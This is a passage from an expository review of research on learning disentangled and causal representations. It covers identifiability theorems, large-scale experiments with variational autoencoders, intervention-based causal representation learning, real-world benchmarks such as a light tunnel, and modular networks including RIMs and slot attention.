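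The theorem generalises this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. Infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones. For factors that don't follow a bell curve, the proof converts each to its percentile and then to the matching value on a bell curve, rotates the results, and converts back. With two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the values 0.84 and 0.50 become 0.76 and 0.24.

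Yes-or-no factors have a similar problem. Suppose the four objects in the world of cubes and balls (red cube, blue cube, red ball and blue ball) are equally common. Then the answers to "is it red?" and "is it a red ball or a blue cube?" are as independent of each other as colour and shape are, and they identify the object just as well.

A network's architecture and training method might still favour the right factors, as Burgess and colleagues supposed, if their biases suit the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested how often existing methods succeeded.

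### Results from 12,600 networks

They trained 12,600 networks, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The methods were β-VAE, one that gradually loosens the limit on information, two that directly penalise statistical dependence between units, and two that push the units' variances and correlations towards those of the prior. Every network had the same architecture and a ten-unit representation. The datasets were simple, such as dSprites, in which one white shape varies in form, size, rotation and position. Three harder versions of dSprites added random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

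The study used six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors. One of them, the mutual information gap, takes the two units that carry the most information about a factor and divides the difference in how much they carry by the factor's total information. In the toy world of cubes and balls, the property code scores 1 and the rotated code scores 0, because each of the rotated code's units carries half a bit of information about colour.

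On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, which determines factors such as the initial weights. No method was consistently best, and a run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

Locatello and colleagues tried to identify the lucky runs using several quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, but none reliably tracked disentanglement. They also tested whether the settings that had scored best on one dataset worked elsewhere. The resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset with the same measure, in 59.3% on a different dataset, and in 54.9%, barely above chance, when both the dataset and the measure changed.

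Some networks did separate the factors, but identifying those networks required already knowing the factors. The earlier successes probably relied on such knowledge too. Higgins and colleagues had proposed choosing β with weakly labelled data or, if there was none, by looking at the resulting pictures. Someone who looks through the runs and keeps the one in which a unit changes only an object's size has in effect supplied a label.

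The methods weren't very good even at producing independent representations. A stronger penalty usually made the values randomly drawn from the encoder's distribution less correlated with one another. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and these generally became more correlated. The main exception was a method that directly penalises correlations between the means.

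Disentanglement also didn't clearly help with later tasks. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to read the factors from each representation, and compared their accuracy after 100 examples with their accuracy after 10,000. Networks with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably need fewer examples. On some datasets they allowed higher accuracy, but this may only be because their representations contained more information. Locatello and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results, since so few of the networks were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the extended version of the study, also reports that different measures don't always count the same representations as disentangled.

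### What a few labels or pairs of images add

The theorem assumes that the learner has only separate, unlabelled images, but very little extra information is enough. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 networks and found that 100 labelled images, or 0.01% of dSprites, could identify the ones that had separated the factors well. The labels did not have to be exact, since rounding every factor to at most five values did little harm, and neither did replacing a tenth of the labels with random ones. Using the labels in training as well as for selection usually worked better than using them for selection alone, and did so in 70.5% of comparisons with 100 exact labels. But a network trained only on the labels did worse than networks that also learned from unlabelled images, so the unsupervised objective helped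 too.

Pairs of related images can replace the labels. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs in which only some factors change, as in two nearby frames of a video of a robot arm. Changing only the hue alters one unit of the correct code but both u₁ and u₂ in the rotated code, so a learner that knows how many factors changed, though not which, can reject the rotated code. They proved that under certain conditions this determines every factor, up to reordering the units and rescaling each one. The proof still assumes that the factors are independent, and it needs pairs of images whose sets of unchanged factors overlap in exactly one factor. With five factors, this requires at least two to change at a time.

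In practice, the method can be used without specifying how many factors changed. It compares the encoder's outputs for the two images, treats the units that differ least as unchanged, and replaces each of those units' two values with their average. Networks trained this way were clearly better disentangled than those trained on single images. They worked best when few factors changed, even though the proof doesn't cover the sparsest changes. Researchers could also pick out good runs without labels by using the reconstruction error on the pairs.

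These representations did help with later tasks. For example, when a classifier was trained to recognise shapes only from red objects, better disentangled representations tended to give higher accuracy on objects of other colours. Such representations also reduced the number of examples needed to learn abstract visual puzzles, although this advantage disappeared with more training data. The negative result from 2018 therefore seems partly due to the poor representations available at the time.

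The results on pairs are encouraging for Bengio's assumption that few high-level variables change at once, which Locatello and colleagues cite as a motivation. However, they made the pairs by resampling known factors, which guaranteed that only a few nameable variables changed. In ordinary video, more of them might change at once.

### When the factors are correlated

The factors varied independently in all these datasets, as the methods assumed. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when this assumption is wrong. Goyal, who wrote the system-2 programme with Bengio, also co-wrote this paper.

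Träuble and colleagues use the example of body height and foot length, which pose the same problem for independent units as Goyal and Bengio's tables and chairs. A model fits the data better with one unit for overall size and another for foot length relative to height than with one unit for each measurement. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that if the prior makes the units independent but the true factors are dependent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its units mix the factors. In the earlier theorem, the disentangled code fits as well as the alternatives, but here it fits worse.

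They then trained 4,260 networks, most of them without supervision, on images with an artificial correlation between two factors. In one dataset of simple 3D scenes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. On their measure of how hard two factors are to separate, this pair scored 0.38 under the strongest correlation and 0.08 without it, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller in the other two datasets for which they report these scores. Under the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.17 against 0.13 for other pairs in dSprites, and 0.20 against 0.16 in images of a robot arm.

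The mixed units still encoded both factors. In the network that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely, size and angle each varied along a direction that combined two units. The network could also rebuild objects whose combination of size and angle had never occurred in training. A linear correction fitted to 100 labels lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs of images often gave perfect disentanglement even though the pairs contained the same correlation.

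This partly supports Bengio's objection to assuming independence. The assumption pushes a network towards the wrong variables when the right ones are strongly correlated. But the 2018 methods failed even when the factors were independent, and training on pairs succeeded with correlated factors while keeping the independent prior. The bigger problem seems to be too little information about what changes and what stays the same. These experiments also can't show whether a network would learn causal relations, because the researchers created the correlations by choosing which images to include, and no factor influenced another.

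### Would a sparse graph be enough?

Bengio wanted to replace independence with a sparse factor graph. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues formally covers only independent factors, though they expected it to extend to others. A sparse graph does not fully avoid the problem the theorem identifies. Rotating a code generally makes the graph less sparse, but some ways of mixing the variables leave it unchanged.

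In the model where temperature equals 15 − 6.5 × altitude + N₂, suppose that altitude and N₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve. Rescaling both to mean 0 and variance 1, rotating them by 45 degrees as above, and scaling them back gives a "new altitude" and a "new N₂" with the same distributions as the old ones. Putting these into the same equation gives a "new temperature". The new altitude and new temperature have the same joint distribution as the real ones, so they have the same graph with an equally strong link. But the new altitude is highest for places that are both high up and unusually warm for their height, so it isn't altitude in the ordinary sense.

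A similar construction works for any continuous distribution. Replacing each variable with its percentile among cases with the same values of the earlier variables makes the variables independent. One can then mix them and reverse the conversion. Assuming that the variables form a sparse graph therefore isn't enough to identify them from separate, unlabelled observations, even if it describes the world better than assuming independence does.

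This doesn't rule out Bengio's proposal, which also relies on actions, sparse changes over time and language, all of which supply information that separate images lack. Researchers have since proved that networks can recover hidden variables with the help of time order, extra data about each example, sparse mechanisms or restrictions on the model. Interventions are another way around the theorem.

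### Scores that mislead

To check whether a network has recovered the true factors, researchers need a measure, and the most common one has serious flaws. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true factor zᵢ with a different unit of the learned code ẑ, choosing the pairing π that gives the highest average correlation:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

Here d is the number of factors, and a score of 1 is supposed to mean that the network has recovered all of them. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that 25 of 62 recent papers on recovering hidden or causal variables relied on MCC. They tested MCC and its alternatives on codes they had constructed, so they knew what the scores should be.

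Correlated factors inflate MCC. Suppose there are two factors with correlation ρ, and each unit contains one of them plus ε times the other. Then the formula derived by Joshi and colleagues gives

MCC = (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, the score is 0.89 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 for factors with a correlation of 0.9, although the units are equally mixed in both cases. MCC can also overlook missing factors. A code that kept only one of ten independent factors still scored 1.0, because the calculation counted only the factor with a matching unit.

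The opposite error occurs when several units share a factor. If one unit holds the sine of an angle and another holds the cosine, together they determine the angle, but neither matches it alone. Codes of this general kind scored about 0.85 on MCC with two units per factor and 0.65 with ten, though they had lost no information. DCI, a common alternative, checks whether each unit helps to predict only one factor. It fails in a different way, because its score for a thoroughly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of units per factor went from 1.5 to 10.

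With few examples per unit, even noise can score well on MCC. Random codes with as many units as factors scored about 0.3 with ten examples per unit, 0.83 with two, and 0.95 with one. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable below ten examples per unit, and a test of a 4,096-unit language model layer on a few hundred examples has far fewer than that. Another measure, R², was robust to both noise and correlated factors, but it measures only whether a linear readout can predict the factors, so the rotated code gets a perfect score.

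Joshi and colleagues used constructed codes, so they didn't establish how many published results are wrong. Locatello and colleagues scored ten units on thousands of examples, so their studies are fairly safe from the noise problem. Träuble and colleagues' perfect scores with pairs are DCI scores, which correlation tends to lower.

### Recovered factors have no names

A person still has to name each factor, even when a model recovers it perfectly. The guarantee for pairs of images is that each unit will match one factor, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. To find out that unit 5 represents size, someone has to vary it, watch the rebuilt object grow and think of the word. When researchers use labels, the people who wrote them have already chosen the names.

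The datasets also make naming look easier than it is. The dSprites images were generated from shape, size, rotation and position, so any factor a network recovered already had a name. Natural images come with no such list, and there may be several equally good ones. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical resistor with a temperature, resistance, current and voltage. People have names for all four, but only two can vary freely, because temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. A network that represents only temperature and current has all the information, but voltage is also a real quantity that it could represent. Which list is better depends on what it is for.

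## Learning causal variables from interventions

Locatello and colleagues made their pairs of images by changing known factors themselves. An agent could make its own pairs by observing a scene before and after acting on it. Bengio's group proposed finding variables this way in two 2017 papers, *Independently Controllable Features* and *Independently Controllable Factors*. Both call a factor of variation independently controllable if some policy, or rule for choosing actions, changes that factor and no others. An object's position qualifies, for example, because a robot can push a cube without changing its color.

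### Variables that an action can change alone

The learner has to discover the factors and the policies together. An encoder turns each observation s into features f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on, and each feature has its own policy. If an action changes the observation from s to s′, the selectivity of feature k is

|fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)|

Selectivity is feature k's share of the total change across features. Training adjusts the encoder and the policies so that each policy changes mostly its own feature. In the world of cubes and balls, painting a blue ball red changes the property code from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the colour unit has a selectivity of 1. The same action changes the rotated code from (0, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), so each unit has a selectivity of only 0.5. Selectivity therefore favours the property code, whereas statistical independence does not. *Independently Controllable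 Factors* reports that this objective recovered the factors in simple environments, even without a term for reconstructing the image.

A sequel, *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018), replaces the fixed list of features with vectors a network generates for each scene. Each vector describes a possible change, such as switching on the light in a room, and comes with a policy for making that change. The paper calls the vector a distributed representation of the factor's "name". People couldn't read such a name, but it resembles the keys Bengio wanted his verifier to use.

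The definition is hard to satisfy when one variable causes another. Carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers its reading, so no policy can change altitude without changing temperature. Replacing temperature with N₂, the amount by which a place is warmer than its altitude would suggest, would satisfy the definition because climbing doesn't affect N₂. But Goyal and Bengio objected to this same substitution when independence was the goal. An intervention on one variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, but it can still change the other variables' values. Measuring selectivity immediately after an action might avoid the problem when effects are slow, but not when they are instant.

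The approach also can't find anything the agent can't change. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), which returns to the idea, accepts this limit. Its example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp may flicker by itself, so the learner compares what happens after flipping a switch with what happens after doing nothing. This comparison isolates the two properties the switches control, but not the lamp's weight or shape.

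### Speed of adaptation as a clue to cause and effect

Bengio and colleagues proposed in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) that a model with the right causal structure should adapt faster when something changes, because the change affects only a small part of that structure.

Suppose A causes B and each has N possible values. As with altitude and temperature, the causal model P(A) × P(B | A) and the reversed model P(B) × P(A | B) fit the data equally well. The causal model needs N − 1 numbers for P(A), since probabilities add up to 1, and another N − 1 for each value of A, so N² − 1 in total. With N = 10 that is 9 + 90 = 99, and the reversed model needs the same number. If P(A) shifts but A still affects B in the same way, the causal model has to relearn only the 9 numbers for P(A), while the reversed model generally has to relearn all 99, because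 both P(B) and P(A | B) depend on P(A).

One can check this with yes-or-no variables, where each model has three numbers. Here P(A) rises from 0.5 to 0.9:

| Model | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Causal | B, given A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Causal | B, given not A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reversed | B | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Reversed | A, given B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Reversed | A, given not B | 0.20 | 0.69 |

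To turn this difference into a training signal, the learner keeps both models and a number γ that expresses its belief in the direction A → B, as the probability σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ). After a shift, each model predicts every new example and then updates on it. Multiplying the probabilities that a model gave to the examples yields its score, L. The learner then adjusts γ to reduce

R = −log[σ(γ) · L(A → B) + (1 − σ(γ)) · L(B → A)]

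Suppose the learner starts undecided, with γ = 0, and the causal model's log score is higher by 3 over the first 20 examples. L(A → B) is e³, or about 20, times as large as L(B → A), so the gradient pushes the learner's belief in A → B from 50% towards 20/21, or about 95%. Repeated shifts can make the learner almost certain. The early examples matter most, because both models fit equally well again with enough new data.

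The same score can help choose the variables. In another experiment, the learner received only two mixtures of A and B, made by rotating the pair through a fixed angle. It applied its own adjustable rotation and treated the two outputs as a candidate cause and effect. At the wrong angle, each candidate mixes A and B, so a shift in P(A) changes more than one mechanism and adaptation takes longer. By adjusting the angle and γ together, the learner recovered the original variables and the causal direction, though either variable could be its first output.

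The assumption of local change solved the rotation problem that independence cannot resolve. But the learner was given the number of variables (two) and the form of the mixing (a rotation), so it only had to find a single angle.

In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol and colleagues (2020), including Bengio, examined the reasoning. They argued that how far the parameters must move is a better guide to adaptation speed than how many must change. The correct model still has a large advantage when the intervention is on the cause, but the reversed model can adapt faster when it is on the effect.

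In a group where half the people smoke, 10% of the smokers and 1% of the nonsmokers are coughing. Then someone spills pepper, and half of the smokers and half of the nonsmokers cough. The causal model has to change two probabilities, raising both to 50%. The reversed model has to change three, raising the overall share of coughers from 5.5% to 50%, lowering the share of smokers among the coughers from 91% to 50%, and barely changing their share among everyone else. Measured in log-odds, the scale on which networks usually learn probabilities, the squared changes add up to 26 for the causal model and 13 for the reversed one, so the causal model has further to move even though it changes fewer numbers.

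Fast adaptation is therefore good evidence about causal direction only if the learner knows or can assume that the changes affect causes. This seems like a serious limitation for an agent that doesn't yet know what its variables are.

### What one intervention per variable can identify

Later researchers mostly stopped comparing how quickly models adapt and studied what can in principle be determined from interventions. In this field, called causal representation learning, they try to recover hidden variables and the causal relations among them from raw data such as images.

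In the altitude and temperature example, suppose a learner sees only two unlabelled weighted sums of the two variables. It has three datasets. The first contains ordinary records, the second comes from a period when people visited a different range of altitudes, and the third comes from a period when heaters set the temperature regardless of altitude. The probability of an ordinary record is P(altitude) × P(temperature given altitude). Only P(altitude) differs in the second dataset, so dividing a record's probability in the first dataset by its probability in the second cancels the other factor. The ratio therefore depends only on altitude, and the learner can identify altitude as the only weighted sum with which the ratio varies. It can then identify temperature as the weighted sum that is uncorrelated with altitude in the third dataset. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation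 Models*, show that several of the field's theorems rely on the logarithms of ratios like these.

Squires and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*. If linear equations relate the hidden variables and the observations are weighted sums of those variables, one perfect intervention on each variable is enough to recover the variables and their causal graph. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's usual causes, as the heaters do. The order and scales of the recovered variables remain unknown.

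They also proved that leaving out the intervention on even one variable can make the answer ambiguous. Without the heaters, the learner could replace temperature with "temperature + 6.5 × altitude", which equals 15 + N₂ in the model from the first section and has no causal link to altitude. This substitute fits both remaining datasets perfectly, so the learner can't tell whether altitude affects anything.

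*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) drops the linear equations and allows any causal relations among the hidden variables. Observations can be polynomial functions of these variables, as long as different values of the variables give different observations. If the learner's decoder is also a polynomial and reconstructs the data perfectly, each unit of its code must be a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. To separate the variables, the learner uses one dataset per variable, in which that variable stays at a fixed value. Suppose a unit equals p × altitude + q × temperature, and an intervention holds altitude at 2 kilometres. Temperature still varies, so the unit can be constant in this dataset only if q = 0. The learner therefore looks for a unit that is constant in each dataset. When interventions only make a variable's range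 independent of the others' ranges, without fixing its value, the proof may not rule out units that mix several variables.

Two further results allow more complicated images. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) kept the causal relations linear but allowed almost any smooth function from variables to observations. Varıcı and colleagues (2025) allowed both the relations and the function to be nonlinear, but needed more interventions.

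| Result | Relations among the variables | From variables to observations | Interventions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Almost any | Polynomial | One dataset per variable that fixes its value |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, with noise that follows a bell curve | Smooth and reversible | One per variable |
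| Varıcı and colleagues | Smooth | Smooth and reversible | Two different perfect interventions per variable, in matched pairs |

The theorems assume that the learner has unlimited data, and usually that it knows how many variables there are. Each assumption may be reasonable in some settings, but Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that real systems may not satisfy all of them at once. A further difficulty for Bengio's purposes is that someone usually has to know what the variables are before arranging a separate intervention on each one. Experiments on cells are a partial exception, since biologists can switch off a gene without knowing which process it will affect.

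### Five known causes in a light tunnel

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on artificial data generated to match their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tried three of them on a physical device called a light tunnel. It is a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end and a camera that views the source through two rotating polarisers, which are filters that can dim the light. Sensors along the tunnel measure light intensity, the current the source draws and the angles of the polarisers.

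Five settings determine the images: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two polarisers. Their effects are fairly simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights until the camera overexposes. The polarisers scale the light by approximately cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so almost none gets through when they are 90 degrees apart. The scaling depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo that shows where each polariser is. A small network could imitate the images well. Gamella and colleagues reasoned that a method meant for general use should work on something this simple, although success here wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere.

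The researchers also ran each method on simulated images generated from the same settings. The simulator left out the noise, which comes from the sensors and from the light source flickering 2,000 times a second. In both the real and simulated images, the causal relations among the five settings were artificial, because a computer chose the settings using a model the researchers had written. The test can therefore show how well the methods recover variables from real images, but not whether causal relations in the world have the form the theorems assume.

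The contrastive method, from Buchholz and colleagues, learns to distinguish ordinary images from those taken under each intervention, which amounts to learning the ratios described above. It received 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 for each of five interventions that shifted one setting's average. On the simulated images, its mean correlation with the true settings was 0.891, and its causal graph had an error of 2.0, which counts the arrows that differ from the true graph and counts reversed arrows twice. On the real images, the correlation fell to 0.285 and the graph error rose to 7.6. Five runs from different random starting points gave very different graphs, even though the researchers had given the method the number of arrows to draw. The simulated score may be somewhat inflated because the settings were correlated with each other, but the drop is still clear. Gamella and colleagues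 attribute it to the noise, which could make interventions hard to detect.

A second approach compares several views of the same events to find what they share. The camera image depends on all five settings, while the current and the first two light sensors depend only on the three colours. A method by Yao and colleagues (2024) should therefore find the colours by comparing these two views, and it mostly did. In a search over training configurations, a readout from its learned representation typically predicted red, green and blue with R² values of about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

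The method failed on a task that looks easier. An angle sensor's reading is the polariser's angle with a little noise, but when the method compared this reading with the camera image, the R² for the angle was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. The sensor encoder worked, but the image encoder hadn't learned the angle. Using simulated images didn't help. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the failure.

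The third method, CITRIS by Lippe and colleagues (2022), learns from sequences. The researchers recorded 100,000 steps in which green followed red, blue followed green, and the second polariser moved towards or away from the first depending on whether blue was brighter than red. At every step they gave CITRIS a label showing which setting, if any, they had changed. CITRIS assigns a group of units to each setting. On average, each group predicted its own setting with an R² of only 0.092 on real images and 0.120 on simulated ones. The highest R² for predicting another group's setting was over 0.6 in both cases, but should have been near 0. Unlike the original study, this one did not use the true settings to choose among trained models, because nobody would have them in practice.

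The images did contain the information needed to recover the five settings. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted them from new images, with an R² of 0.976 on the data for the first two methods and 0.914 on the sequences. Gamella and colleagues warn against comparing the network's scores with those of the unsupervised methods, because the network's scores serve only to rule out a badly designed dataset. They had also reproduced the methods' earlier results on artificial data and consulted the developers of two of the methods. They still can't say whether wrong assumptions or poor training caused the second and third methods to fail.

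All five settings have ordinary names and are clearly separate causes. Methods designed to find such variables mostly failed to find them, even with help from known interventions, which is discouraging.

### Rendered scenes, and a robot arm

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test built from computer graphics. It has 24 scenes, including people in rooms, falling objects, robots and traffic, each with between 3 and about 100 known variables. On three physics scenes, the best unsupervised method had a mean correlation of 0.577 with the true variables, compared with 0.992 for a network trained on labels. Five methods for video did worse, scoring at most 0.253 on two scenes.

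The contrastive method in this comparison had a mean correlation of only 0.432, but its code as a whole predicted the true variables with an average R² of 0.973. It had kept nearly all the information about the variables without giving each one its own unit. In the terms of the first section, the network had learned a distributed representation of variables that people could name, not a local code.

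The scenes were designed to violate some of the methods' assumptions. The method that scored 0.577 needs at least 2n + 1 environments to separate n changing variables, but the scenes had only four camera views. When Chen and colleagues generated a version with enough views, the method's score clearly improved. In a separate experiment, mislabeling the environments badly hurt performance. These results suggest that the theory correctly identifies what a learner needs, and that anyone who applies these methods without checking their assumptions should expect poor results.

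The task the network must perform with its code also matters. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, kept the causal constraints of two existing methods and changed only the main training task. In a scene with a ball on a slope, replacing image reconstruction with matching two altered versions of the same image raised the mean correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. In robot videos with 57 variables, a similar change raised it from 0.25 to 0.36, while asking the network to fill in hidden parts of the video lowered it to 0.08. They don't have a theory of why some tasks work better. Perhaps reconstruction rewards a network for storing every visible detail, whereas matching rewards it for storing what stays the same.

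Two other papers use the light tunnel for problems that don't require discovering the five settings from images. *CDFM* (2026) describes a network trained entirely on artificial data to work out which variables cause which. The network did well on measurements from the tunnel, but it starts with variables that someone has already measured and named. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the tunnel to study prediction under changed conditions.

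The most encouraging recent result on recovering physical variables from images comes from Acartürk and colleagues, although their images are simulated. They generated views of a robot arm from two cameras and tried to recover the angles of its six joints without labels. Their first experiment satisfied all the usual assumptions, including two matched interventions per joint. After they used a separate set of 1,000 samples to set the scale of each recovered variable, typical errors ranged from 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 for the worst. A supervised method needed labels for about 6,500 poses to reach similar accuracy. With labels for the whole dataset, its errors were 2 to 6 degrees.

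Their second experiment used videos in which moving one joint also disturbed the others. They had proved that under weaker assumptions a learner can still find a block of units that together represent all the variables the interventions affect, even if it can't separate them. The videos violated these weaker assumptions too, but the method still helped. In a code with 32 units, the units set aside for the joints predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 when the model was trained only to reconstruct the images. A block is a more realistic goal, though further from Bengio's. Like a slot, it has a clear role as a group, but any single angle may be spread over all its units.

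### Yes-or-no variables

Most of these theorems concern continuous variables, whereas many words refer to categories. The scale of a variable that a network recovers is also arbitrary. If one unit tracks height, nothing in the learned representation shows where "tall" begins.

In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) study hidden variables that are either on or off. Under their assumptions, data without interventions determine these variables except for their order, and the causal graph except for the direction of some arrows. The proof does not rule out exceptions at some parameter values, but these values form a set of measure zero.

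Restricting each hidden variable to two values is not enough to identify the variables, since in the world of cubes and balls the question "is it a red ball or a blue cube?" could still replace shape. Zhang and colleagues rule out such alternatives by assuming that each measurement depends on only some of the hidden variables, and that no variable influences every measurement that another one does. Suppose three instruments respond to colour and three others to shape, which satisfies both assumptions. If a learner replaces shape with the red-ball-or-blue-cube question, working out the shape requires both that answer and the colour, so the shape instruments now depend on both variables. Colour then influences all six instruments, including the three that the new variable influences, which violates the second assumption. A further condition, that a measurement is highest when all the variables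 it depends on are on, prevents the learner from confusing "red" with "not red".

This sparsity differs from Bengio's because it limits the links between variables and observations, not the links among the variables. It seems more natural for a school test, where each question needs only a few skills, than for a photograph, where a change in lighting can alter almost every pixel.

The method first estimates how likely each combination of hidden values is, then draws artificial examples from that estimate and searches for a graph that explains them. In simulations with five variables in a chain, the average number of errors in the complete graph fell from 0.38 with 1,000 samples to zero with 10,000. A model with 13 variables and yes-or-no measurements was much harder to recover. Even with 7,000 samples, the method made about 14 errors in a graph of 81 arrows.

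Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to the time that 620 American eighth-graders spent on 29 mathematics questions. The variables were seven skills, such as algebra, geometry and reasoning. The learned graph linked knowing, applying and reasoning in a path, which is plausible, but nobody knows the true graph. The test's designers had supplied the list of skills and specified which skills each question required, so the method learned only how the skills were related, not the skills themselves.

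The method did discover causal variables in 10,000 artificial images of balls and a seesaw. Two balls may sit on a tray on the right. If both are there, the ball on the left rises with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2. When it rises, it usually reveals another ball behind it. The researchers reduced each image to 256 black or white cells and set the method to look for four variables. It recovered the correct graph, including the direction of every arrow. It could do so without interventions because two causes that share an effect produce a particular pattern in the data. Here, the two tray balls are independent overall but become related once one knows whether the left ball has risen.

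Each of the four variables is local and stands for something a short sentence can describe, such as "the left ball is up". Zhang and colleagues named the variables by turning on one at a time and looking at where in the picture a ball became more likely.

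## Entities as variables in slot networks and language models

Each variable that Zhang and colleagues recovered belonged to a ball in one particular place, so learning how that ball behaves would not help with a new one. Goyal and Bengio wanted networks to store general rules and apply them to any object whose key matches. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) argued in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* that attention makes this possible because it lets a network apply the same function to different objects, as a program does with different inputs. Several groups designed networks around this idea. Language models later acquired a similar ability without anyone designing it in, so comparing them with these networks can suggest how much structure a network needs from the start.

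### Modules that compete for the input

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Usually every part of the memory can affect every other part. To keep six unrelated processes apart, such a network would have to set five-sixths of its connections to exactly zero. Goyal and colleagues instead divided the memory into modules, called Recurrent Independent Mechanisms or RIMs, each with its own weights. Every step has four stages:

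1. Each module computes a query from its memory and compares it with the keys of the input elements, plus one blank element.
2. The modules that pay the least attention to the blank element become active. The designer fixes their number in advance, for example at four out of six.
3. Each active module updates its memory using the input it selected. The other modules keep their memories unchanged.
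4. The active modules read from the memories of all the modules, again through attention.

The hope was that modules would come to match separate processes in the world, such as the motions of two balls that affect each other only when they collide.

In one of the main experiments, networks read a short string of characters, received a long run of blank inputs, and then had to reproduce the string. They trained with 50 blanks and were tested with 200. The RIMs' error stayed at 0.00. The error of an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, rose to 3.56 with the same memory size, and a transformer's rose to 0.54. This is impressive, but it is weak evidence for interchangeable arguments, because an inactive module keeps its memory intact however long the wait lasts, so a network could succeed without ever applying a rule to a new object.

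A test with bouncing balls addresses the claim more directly. After training on videos of four balls, RIMs predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and doubling the LSTM's size barely changed the gap. But the advantage can depend on how many modules are active. Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to read handwritten digits pixel by pixel and tested them on larger images. At one of the larger sizes, RIMs classified 73.4% correctly with four of six modules active but only 43.1% with five active, compared with 52.2% for the LSTM.

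### Messages from a shared codebook

People who have met different cats can still talk about cats because they share the word. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) gave the parts of a network a similar shared vocabulary. Their method cuts each message, which is a vector, into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest of L vectors in a codebook that all the parts use. Training adjusts the codebook along with the rest of the network. With G = 15 and L = 30, the parts can still send 30¹⁵, or about 10²², different messages.

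They tested the method on questions about simple coloured shapes. A transformer's accuracy on questions about how two objects are related rose from 76% to 88% when its messages had eight segments. Accuracy rose only from 97.75% to 98.75% on questions about a single object, which need less communication.

The evidence on generalisation comes from other networks. RIMs with discrete messages did better at adding numbers when the test sequences differed in length from the training sequences. Graph networks, which pass messages between objects, trained on scenes with five objects and then predicted movement more accurately in scenes with two or three. They also improved on all eight Atari games tested. Liu and colleagues count six of these improvements as statistically significant, although only five of their p-values are below 0.05.

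Making the messages between modules discrete worked better than making the modules' inputs or memories discrete, which fits the idea that a shared vocabulary helps separate parts work together. Like words, the codes are discrete and shared, but they aren't trained to match the words people use.

### Slots that compete for an image

A network also has to find objects before it can apply rules to them. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ordinary image network that gives one feature vector for each small region of the picture. Its method sorts these regions into K slots, each of which is a vector. All slots start as random draws from the same learned distribution, so any slot can end up holding any object.

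The method then scores how well each region i matches each slot j, and turns the scores Mᵢⱼ into weights:

weightᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

Each region's weights add up to 1 across the slots, so if one slot gets more of a region, the others get less. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights would instead add up to 1 across the regions, and every slot could put most of its weight on the same region.

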